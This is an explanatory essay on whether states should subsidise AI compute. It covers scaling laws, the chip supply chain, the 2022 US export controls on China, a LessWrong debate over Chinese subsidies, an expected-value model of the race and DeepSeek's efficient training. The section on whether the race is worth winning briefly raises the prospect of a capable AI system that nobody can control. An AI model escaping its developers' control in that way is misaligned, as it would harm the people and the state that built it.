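# Should a state that believes in AI scaling subsidise compute to win a technology race?

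## Scaling, chips and the ways a state can pay for them

Governments now spend public money on chips and data centres for artificial intelligence. One argument for this spending is that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, so a state in a technology race should secure as much of that power as it can, almost regardless of price. Critics reply that a state facing a much larger bloc of rivals would spend the money and lose anyway, and some doubt that the race is worth winning. The dispute took on practical importance in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

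### Training and running a model

A language model, the kind of AI system this argument is about, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

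"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave a rule of thumb for counting the operations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to predict one token, and about 4N more to work out how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while running the finished model takes about 2N for every token it processes.

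Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text requires about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Running the trained model takes 140 billion operations per token. Once it has processed 4.2 trillion tokens, three times the training text, running it has used as much compute as training it did. A state that wants its hospitals and firms to use AI therefore needs chips long after the training run ends.

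Most developers now follow pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, with a second stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt before it can be scored.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

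Researchers measure pretraining by the model's error, or loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

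Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the American company OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, text or parameters. The internal shape of the network hardly mattered. For compute, C, their fitted formula was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary of tokens. The field calls such a formula a scaling law. Its practical use is forecasting: a developer fits the curve to cheap training runs and reads off what an expensive one should achieve.

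Much of the subsidy argument depends on the exponent, which is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. A state that spends three times as much on compute as its rival, with everything else equal, gets a model whose loss is about 5% lower.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training many of them on about 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, each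 by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments to the model as training proceeds) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they had to be.

Their formula separates the sources of error:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited training text, because text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Most of the avoidable error came from too little text. For roughly the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters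 and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including a large multi-subject exam on which it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, and it cost a quarter as much to run.

Because of the floor, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the total loss only from 1.94 to about 1.86, a cut of 4%, well short of 11%. Measured against the part above the floor, the same step is a cut of 29%. Any single percentage for the value of extra chips therefore depends on the choice of formula and baseline. The constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The rule of equal growth is better supported, because two other methods in the 2022 paper gave nearly the same answer.

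### What lower error buys

The scaling hypothesis holds that AI gains general ability mainly by using more compute, more data and larger models. This is a broader claim than the scaling laws, which describe how well models predict text, so one can accept the laws and still doubt the hypothesis.

OpenAI's chief scientist comes close to endorsing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's loss figures on code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The loss fell by only about a sixth between GPT-4 and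 that model, which is a reason to be wary of dismissing an 11% cut as small, though reinforcement learning also improved a great deal over the same years and accounts for part of the progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. So pretraining has not stalled, but it is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from chips, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates and better algorithms would also steepen that curve. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training operations, and a finance ministry should want the same.

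Models with equal loss can also differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models whose parameters anyone can download, ability at a constant loss rises about half as fast as the best such models improve overall.

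Does reinforcement learning scale as well? It does, along a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question and fitted an S-shape:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ its starting share, A a ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the possible gain has been achieved, and B the steepness. With B set to 1 for illustration, ten times C_mid delivers 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times delivers 99%, so more chips beyond that add almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted its results at 100,000. But the ceiling depended on how the model was trained. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that extra compute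 could not have delivered on the old curve.

Later work suggests that these forecasts transfer poorly between tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found reliable laws in two video games across a hundredfold range of compute, but only after replacing the raw game score with a chess-style rating. They argue that such laws need not exist for every environment. A state therefore has decent reason to expect that more compute will yield a better model, but no formula for what the improvement will be worth to its economy or army.

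### From a chip's design to the data centre

Producing an AI chip involves several countries. American companies do most of the design. Nvidia and AMD lay out the circuits, using software largely from other American firms, but own no chip factories. Chinese companies, chiefly Huawei, also design AI chips.

Chip factories, called fabs, build up circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. The critical step is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of each layer onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. The mirrors in those machines come from Zeiss in Germany. Japan is strong in the coatings, and American and Japanese firms make most of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers.

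TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process in mass production. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the nearest alternatives. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory on a single base, happens largely in Taiwan. Finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres. The United States has the largest share of data centres, followed by China. No state controls every step, so one that spends public money to stop relying on one foreign supplier usually still depends on several others.

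The steps also take very different amounts of time. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A fab needs clean rooms, ultrapure water and hundreds of specialised machines with long waiting lists. Making an advanced chip takes something like a thousand process steps, and if each one left 99.9% of the chips intact, only 37% would survive them all. So even after a fab is fully equipped, engineers spend many months finding and fixing small defects before it makes money. Much of the skill this requires exists only in people who have done it before.

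A data centre is simpler to build, since it is a building with power, cooling and network cables, filled with ready-made equipment. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first 100,000 Nvidia chips running in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. Data centres more usually take one to three years, and the electricity supply often causes delays. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon estimates that building compute takes months to years, while expanding energy and materials takes years to decades. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a model of national competition without numerical estimates. In the model, accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water and skilled workers each arrive after a different delay, so a country can accumulate chips that it has no power to run.

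### Forms of support

States have many ways to pay, and each puts the risk in a different place.

| Form | What the state does | Where it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays part of the cost of a fab or data centre | The firm might have built it anyway |
| Tax credit | Cuts a firm's tax bill in proportion to its investment | The total cost has no fixed limit |
| State equity | Buys shares in a firm | Officials hesitate to let a failing firm close |
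| Cheap power | Sells electricity below the market price | Other customers pay, or the grid runs short |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot | The cost stays out of sight until a default |
| Voucher | Gives researchers or small firms credit for renting compute | Demand rises while the supply of chips stays the same |
| Public supercomputer | Buys machines and allots time on them | The hardware ages within a few years |
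| Guaranteed purchase | Commits to buying chips or compute in advance | The state may be left with an inferior product |

The purpose of a subsidy matters more than its form. A chip subsidy pays for designing or making chips, or the machines that make them. A compute subsidy lowers the cost of building or using AI computing power, whoever made the chips. Vouchers and public supercomputers are compute subsidies, while most of the other instruments can serve either purpose. A compute subsidy can work within a year or two, but if the chips are foreign, much of the money goes abroad and the supplier's government can still block further shipments. A chip subsidy may take most of a decade to produce anything competitive, and the new fab may then sell its output to foreign AI companies.

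If the scaling hypothesis is right and more compute means more capable AI, a state has an obvious motive to help its developers get compute. The case for making the chips at home also assumes that the state cannot count on buying them. Britain or Germany might worry that allies will one day restrict supply, while China was already largely unable to count on buying the best chips after October 2022.

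## The 2022 dispute over whether China should fund chips at any cost

The United States cut China off from the best AI chips in two steps. First, the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD that they needed a licence to sell their top AI chips there, in letters that became public on 1 September 2022. Many commentators thought this would backfire. They reasoned that Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not catch up because they had too few customers. Removing Nvidia, which by one estimate made 95% of AI chip sales in China, would give them a market. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepted this reasoning but thought it applied only to the first step of a policy whose second step came on 7 October.

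### The controls of October 2022

For finished chips, the October rules required exporters to get a licence for any processor that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Games consoles don't need such fast links, so their chips stayed legal. The restriction covered every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

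Chinese firms could still design their own chips, so the rules also targeted the factories that would make them. The United States used its foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on American machines, so a Taiwanese factory that made a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer would risk losing its supply of equipment. In the comments on *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a summary of the rules by poppinfresh (2022), one reader offered CodeGeeX, a Chinese code-writing model trained entirely on Huawei chips, as a sign that China was building alternatives. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out that TSMC had made those chips and could no longer do so.

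The remaining option was to make the chips in China. The rules required licences, again refused by default, for machines that make logic chips at the 16-nanometre generation or better (smaller numbers denote newer generations), with similar limits for memory chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, about five years after Intel. At Chinese plants that had already passed the thresholds, the rules also cut off some older equipment and stopped American citizens from servicing the machines. Earlier administrations had tried to keep American chipmaking two generations ahead, but Allen concluded that this one wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. The rules also restricted the American components that a Chinese company would need to build its own chipmaking machines.

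The licence requirement had an obvious gap, because it covered only chips that passed both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Washington dropped the link-speed test in a broader set of rules on 17 October 2023. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, interpreted the new rules as the United States acting as the de facto regulator of the global chip industry.

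### The missing bailout

In October 2022 a member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, posted a short analysis called *US restricts GPU sales to China*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI runs on.) The longest comments under it came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and an early public advocate of the scaling hypothesis. He at first feared that Chinese chip firms might go bankrupt one after another, each taking down the companies that depended on it, and that once the engineers had scattered, China would have to rebuild the industry almost from nothing.

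He came back to the subject in late November. The embargo was holding and the damage was heavy, as he had expected, but he was surprised that Beijing had announced no rescue. He had assumed that a government that had already put $100 billion into chips would respond by raising that to $200 billion. His evidence that no money was coming was indirect but reasonable. Biren, a Chinese GPU designer, had dismissed a third of its staff, and SMIC had halved its investment. Companies that expect large subsidies within months do not usually lay off engineers who are hard to replace. Bloomberg had also reported that chipmakers told officials at emergency meetings that the controls could doom their industry, and that the officials replied that domestic demand would keep them going.

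Gwern saw three options for Xi Jinping: bail out the industry, invade Taiwan and so take TSMC out of the competition, or accept defeat. He set invasion aside for the sake of argument, which left accepting defeat. He called this position "insane" from a "scaling-pilled" perspective, that is, for someone convinced by the scaling hypothesis, and thought a moderate view of AI led to much the same conclusion. China would be paying more for chips at least five years out of date, in a technology that might one day decide wars.

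His list of options left out fast following, in which a state lets others pay for discoveries and copies them soon after. Gwern came close to describing this two years later in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), which argued that Chinese labs imitated Western results because imitation was less risky, and that they would keep matching each achievement after the leaders had moved on. He considered this underperformance, though a government with other uses for the money could see it as a bargain.

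### How neglect might look reasonable from Beijing

After calling the decision "insane", Gwern tried to work out what Xi would have to believe for it to make sense, though he admitted that this was amateur speculation.

Much of his answer concerned Xi's experience. The chip crises Xi had watched were shortages of ordinary chips. American sanctions had deprived Huawei of the millions of parts it needed for phones and network equipment, and Huawei had survived. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian factories ran short of old, specialised chips unrelated to AI. Even the October controls had so far done familiar kinds of damage, such as leading Apple to freeze a plan to buy memory from the Chinese firm YMTC. Xi had never seen a country lose a war for lack of AI chips. He had also spent years restraining China's internet companies, whose executives could best have explained to him what such chips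 were for. Meanwhile, the property slump and the zero-COVID policy were putting pressure on the budget.

Gwern also thought a leader would find this kind of mistake hard to notice. Chinese labs could keep using the chips they had, buy a few more on the grey market and publish respectable papers. Missile engineers short of chips would run their simulations at lower resolution, their managers would report that all was well, and nobody would learn otherwise until a war. This is probably the best part of his reconstruction, but the same problem applies equally to a government that spends too much. It never sees what else the money would have bought, and if no war comes, it can claim that the chips prevented one.

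Then, on 13 December, Reuters reported that China was preparing a support package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). Gwern added a note to his comment welcoming the news as a sign that the leadership was acting rationally after all. He had explained a decision that Xi had not made, though he had also shown how a government could rationally decline a chip race. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had taught Chinese students online, had judged the direction better in October, when he commented on the post by poppinfresh. He predicted that the controls would show Beijing that Washington considered AI central to future power, and that this was a good way to make China invest more.

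Most of the reported $143 billion package was to subsidise purchases of Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, at 20% of the price. If only half of the money went on these subsidies, it would support about $358 billion of purchases. The whole world spent a little over $100 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and Chinese suppliers accounted for a small part of that. The government could not have spent the money quickly in this way, because there were not enough Chinese-made machines to buy. One commenter on LessWrong thought the package was too little and too late. Beijing never announced it as reported, though it did set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024.

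### China's resources against the bloc's

Before the Reuters report, another commenter had asked Gwern whether he really meant that China should pour in subsidies until it caught up. The commenter asked how China could expect to win when its GDP was $18 trillion, against $58 trillion for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. China had also started about a decade behind and, as Gwern himself had said, had more fraud in its research.

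Gwern answered that he did mean it. He argued that for a believer in scaling, accepting a permanent limit on GPUs was like expelling Jewish scientists in 1935 and banning uranium mining. As with the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, "you pay whatever it costs, and it costs what it costs." He granted that success would be hard, but said Beijing could clearly do more for chips, since it was stimulating other parts of the economy.

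As a share of the economy, the reported $143 billion package was similar in size to the Manhattan Project. It was about 0.8% of China's output in 2022, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, just under 1% of American output in 1945. In other respects, the comparison makes China's chances look better than they were. The United States had the largest economy in the world, Germany had no programme of similar size, and no foreign government controlled the supply of the machines that the Americans needed. The Americans also had a fixed goal, because an atomic bomb remains a terrible weapon after a rival builds a better one. A fab that reaches the 2022 frontier in 2032 is ten years out of date.

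The GDP figures make the opposing case look simpler than it is. The OECD could match $143 billion with about 0.25% of its output, a third of the share China would need. But the OECD has no common treasury, and its 38 members include countries such as Colombia that have little to do with advanced chips, while Taiwan is not a member. A bloc may also spend less than it could. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in July 2022, provided $52 billion for the American industry and a tax credit worth an estimated $24 billion more, together about half of the reported Chinese package.

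A later commenter made the point in a way that depends less on budgets, calling the production of top AI chips a "world ability". It is spread across Dutch, German, Japanese and American suppliers, nearly all of them exposed to American pressure. No bloc has this ability unless the United States and Europe count as one, and the commenter thought it more likely than not that China would never acquire it. This objection is stronger than the one from GDP because China lacks know-how that a few dozen firms built up over decades. Money can buy such know-how only slowly, and often not at all under an embargo.

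The sceptical commenter eventually put the chance of China having a world-leading fab at below 1% within ten years and below 5% within twenty, whatever China did. The commenter called these figures off-the-cuff and was open to changing them. Neither deadline has arrived. SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre chip by July 2022, two years after the United States blacklisted it, and Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* reports that Huawei's AI chips come from SMIC's 7-nanometre process. That is real progress, but TSMC reached the same generation in 2018, and SMIC makes these chips on Western lithography machines.

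The larger problem with the forecast is that it concerns fabs, while Gwern was arguing about AI. A country without the best fab may still train strong models by using a larger number of worse chips, drawing on stockpiles or renting computers abroad. A country with a 1% chance of having the best fab could therefore have a much higher chance of competitive AI, but nobody in the thread separated the two.

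Another participant asked whether China might aim at older chips instead. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had suggested that China could gain an advantage in chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older if TSMC were out of action. Cars, appliances and many weapons use such chips, and the October rules did not restrict most of the machines for making them. This would be good industrial policy and would give China something to bargain with. But it would mean accepting Gwern's point about AI, since nobody trains frontier models on chips that old.

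### Whether the race is worth winning

The next objection concerned the goal rather than the odds. A commenter thought "insane" was a strange word for declining to race, and compared it to saying that Japan would have been insane not to attack Pearl Harbor after the American oil embargo. The commenter argued that this reasoning works only for a state that wants regional or world dominance above everything else, and did not see why a leader's sanity should be judged by that standard.

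Gwern replied that dominance was China's avowed goal, so it was fair to ask why its leaders were making choices that lowered their chances. He did not share the goal. He thought that Xi's pursuit of power had left the Chinese people worse off, and that a Manhattan Project for scaling would not help them either. He was therefore claiming only that, if scaling is true, a state that wants to be first above all else defeats its own purpose by giving up on chips. A government that mainly wants prosperity or security can accept this argument and still decline to spend the money. A separate comment offered a more ordinary motive for funding chips, which is that weapons designers need advanced computers for their simulations.

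Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, objected for a different reason. He argued that anyone who really believed in scaling ought to conclude that scaling AI kills you. He compared the supposed strategic advantage to a loaded gun that a state can point at its own head. He asked why anyone would criticise China for failing to do something self-destructive that would make sense only under a particular mixture of true and false beliefs, which China did not hold.

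One reply pointed out that Bensinger had combined two beliefs, since scaling leads to disaster only if alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, is also extremely difficult. The commenter then sketched an argument for investing anyway. If alignment is very hard, everyone will probably die whatever China does, because Western companies will build the dangerous system. If it is easier, the country with the most powerful AI will dominate. Investing makes no difference in the first case and helps in the second, so China should invest.

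This has the form of a dominance argument, in which one choice is at least as good as the other however the world turns out. It works only if the choice does not affect how the world turns out, and here it might. Researchers could be able to solve alignment in fifteen years but not in five, and a Chinese crash programme could frighten American companies into taking only five. The commenter acknowledged that an arms race might make alignment harder, but thought that some version of the argument still held. Whether it does depends on how much racing adds to the danger, which nobody in the thread estimated.

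### Four premises

With the exchange laid out, it is possible to write down what someone must believe to get from scaling to a subsidy:

1. More compute gives better AI.
2. Better AI gives a state power.
3. Public money buys compute.
4. The added chance of success is worth the cost.

The scaling hypothesis covers only the claim that more compute produces better AI. The evidence for that claim is good, but the returns from each extra chip are small. Under the 2020 formula, tripling the compute lowers a model's loss by about 5%.

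Better AI makes a state more powerful only if its lead is large enough to matter, the lead lasts, and its army and companies put the models to work before rivals obtain similar ones. Gwern offered plausible examples, such as the missile simulations, but no measurements. Bensinger's objection also applies, because a sufficiently capable system that nobody can control gives no power to the state that built it.

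In 2022, Britain or Germany could turn money into compute by ordering chips from Nvidia, but China had to fund a chip industry first and hope that it would produce them. Owning chips is also not enough for a frontier training run, which needs a very large number of them in one place, tightly connected and working without faults for months. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern guessed that mainland China held hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips by November 2024, but scattered in lots of a dozen here and a thousand there.

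He had also changed his mind about what was holding China back. In a deliberately pessimistic argument that he did not claim to hold strongly, he said that lifting the sanctions would not change the overall situation. Customers were reluctant to pay for AI, founders risked personal ruin if a start-up failed, and he could not see who at the big companies had the will to build at the largest scale. He even doubted that there was a real AI arms race. If that is right, more money for fabs would not have addressed the main obstacles.

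*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a chip a quarter as efficient can still be cheaper to run models on where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This helps a state with poor chips and cheap power. But the essay also notes that if OpenAI will pay twice as much for compute as Chinese companies will, there is pressure to put data centres where OpenAI can use them. A state that subsidises chips without controlling who rents them may therefore end up subsidising a foreign lab.

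Most of the 2022 argument was about the remaining premise, that the added chance is worth the cost. Believing in scaling makes this premise harder to defend for a state in China's position. If compute largely determines who leads, a bloc with three times the economy and the suppliers on its side will probably stay ahead. Gwern's strongest premise is therefore consistent with his critic's pessimism. The weaker side has more reason for hope if clever methods can substitute for chips, but then it also has less reason to spend everything on chips.

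### What the prize would have to be worth

The dispute over cost can be put into a short calculation. Let C be the cost of the subsidy, V the value of winning compared with losing, and Δp the amount by which the subsidy raises the chance of winning. The subsidy is worth its cost if

Δp × V > C

so the prize must be worth at least C / Δp. If the $143 billion package adds one percentage point to China's chances, the prize has to be worth $143 billion divided by 0.01, or $14.3 trillion. If it adds five points, $2.9 trillion is enough. The table also includes a hypothetical programme of $1 trillion, since "whatever it costs" sets no upper limit.

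| Added chance of winning | Prize needed for $143 billion | Prize needed for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $143 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| 1 percentage point | $14.3 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 5 percentage points | $2.9 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 20 percentage points | $0.7 trillion | $5 trillion |

The sceptic's forecasts of 1% and 5% were upper limits on China's total chance of getting a leading fab, even with an all-out effort. A subsidy cannot add more than that total chance. If those forecasts are right and winning means having a leading fab, the prize must therefore be worth at least $14.3 trillion at 1%, or $2.9 trillion at 5%, to justify the spending. Both minimums rise if the prize comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the $2.9 trillion becomes about $5.2 trillion for a prize that arrives in twenty years.

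The higher figure is about 80% of China's output in 2022. Spread out as a permanent income at the same discount rate, it comes to $429 billion a year, or 2.4% of that output, while $2.9 trillion comes to about $86 billion a year, or 0.5%. V is the difference between winning and losing, which may be much smaller than the value of AI itself. V could therefore fall short of these figures even if AI adds more than 2.4% to a large economy, as many people expect. Suppose AI eventually adds a tenth to Chinese output, or $1.8 trillion a year, and the only benefit of winning is getting this one year earlier. V is then $1.8 trillion, which is too little whether the package raises the chance of winning by one percentage point or five. The package is justified at these odds only if the leader gains something that a follower never gets, such as lasting military superiority.

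China would recover some of the money even if it lost the race, because a programme that failed to produce a leading fab might still produce a profitable industry in older chips. If those side benefits were worth $100 billion, the race would have to justify only the remaining $43 billion. If the spending raised China's chance of winning by one percentage point, the prize would then need to be worth $4.3 trillion. This is the best argument for the commenter's suggestion of older chips, and it favours spending on things that are useful however well the programme does.

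The calculation also shows why a state shouldn't pay whatever it costs. If winning were worth $18 trillion, a full year of China's output, it would justify spending up to $180 billion to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. If the next $820 billion bought only one more point, the state should stop well before spending it. The sceptic allowed that even a 1% chance would be worth taking if dominance were the only goal. This is correct, because such a state places no value on anything else the money could buy, but any other state has a limit on what it should spend.

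Gwern suggested that the consequences of losing might be existential, which would make V enormous and the limit very high. But anyone who argues this way also has to include Bensinger's worry in the calculation. If the programme adds one percentage point to the chance of winning and a tenth of a point to the chance of a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, the two effects cancel out, and the state has spent $143 billion for no expected net benefit.

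Finally, Δp depends on how rivals respond to the subsidy. Suppose the package would add one percentage point if nobody responded, but the United States and its allies also spend more, cutting the gain to a fifth of a point. The prize needed to justify the package then rises from $14.3 trillion to $71.5 trillion, about 70% of world output in 2022.

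## Chinese AI labs with fewer chips

Since 2022, American labs have had far more chips than Chinese ones, which provides a rough test of the premise that more compute gives better AI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's best public model. Reports had spread that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training. On 27 January many investors seemed to decide that the premise had failed, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value.

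### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024 and trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Like the A800, the H800 was a very good training chip that the October 2022 rules failed to cover. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the United States lost a year because of this oversight.

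The $6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At about $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s would have cost around $60 million. Heim said DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened, though other accounts say 10,000.

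The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule, which counts six operations per parameter per token, therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek hid extra chips.

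Most of the saving came from the design of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. In nearly every layer, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and the rest do nothing. A conventional model of the same size would need 18 times as many operations per token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Lower precision increases rounding errors, so the engineers scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the running totals at higher precision. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, to cope with the slow links, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange results at the same time.

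R1 added reinforcement learning to V3. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This avoided the need for a second network, often as large as the first, which a common alternative trains to judge how promising an answer is. An early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71% on a hard American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, not counting the cost of V3. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known model of this type, only four months before R1 came out.

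### Does efficiency replace chips?

After DeepSeek trained a model on 2,048 chips, some commentators concluded that clever methods beat scale and that a state would waste its money on chips. Heim disagreed, because DeepSeek had good chips from before export controls tightened. The controls also affect how many chips a country can get over several years, so one model released in 2024 is weak evidence of their effect.

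Efficiency gains also don't remove the advantage of having more chips. If a new method makes each chip do the work of five, a lab with 2,000 chips gains the equivalent of 8,000 more, while a lab with 100,000 gains 400,000. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American rivals could use them too. In the 2020 scaling formula, a tenfold compute advantage lowers the loss by 11% whether or not both sides have become more efficient, because only the ratio of compute matters. Chips still seem to matter to DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to more of them his biggest barrier, as Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* notes.

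But the ratio matters less where performance has a ceiling. On the S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning, with B again set to 1, a lab whose compute equals C_mid gets half of the possible gain and a lab with ten times as much gets 91%, a difference of 41 points. If both labs then learn a method that makes every chip ten times as productive, the smaller lab rises to 91% and the larger to 99%, and the difference shrinks to 8 points. Shared efficiency gains can therefore help the smaller lab catch up on tasks that a model can almost fully learn, such as school mathematics or reading a medical scan. They help much less in a contest between two systems, such as one that attacks a computer network and one that defends it.

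### Counting the chips

No government publishes a full count of its country's AI chips. Analysts usually start with sales by Nvidia and other designers, sort the buyers by country, and convert the chips into a common unit based on operations per second. They then add Chinese-made chips and a guess at the number of smuggled chips, which is the least reliable part of the estimate.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, wrote that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. For new chips in 2026, he used projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China.

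These ratios compare the compute each country adds, so total compute changes more slowly than they might suggest. Suppose the United States starts the year with ten units of compute and China with one, and the United States adds another ten. At 31 to 1, China adds 0.32 units, and the American lead in total compute grows to about 15 to 1. At 10 to 1, China adds one unit and the lead stays at 10 to 1. At 2 to 1, China adds five units and the lead falls to 3.3 to 1 by the end of the year. An American decision to sell chips to China could help it more than most subsidies would.

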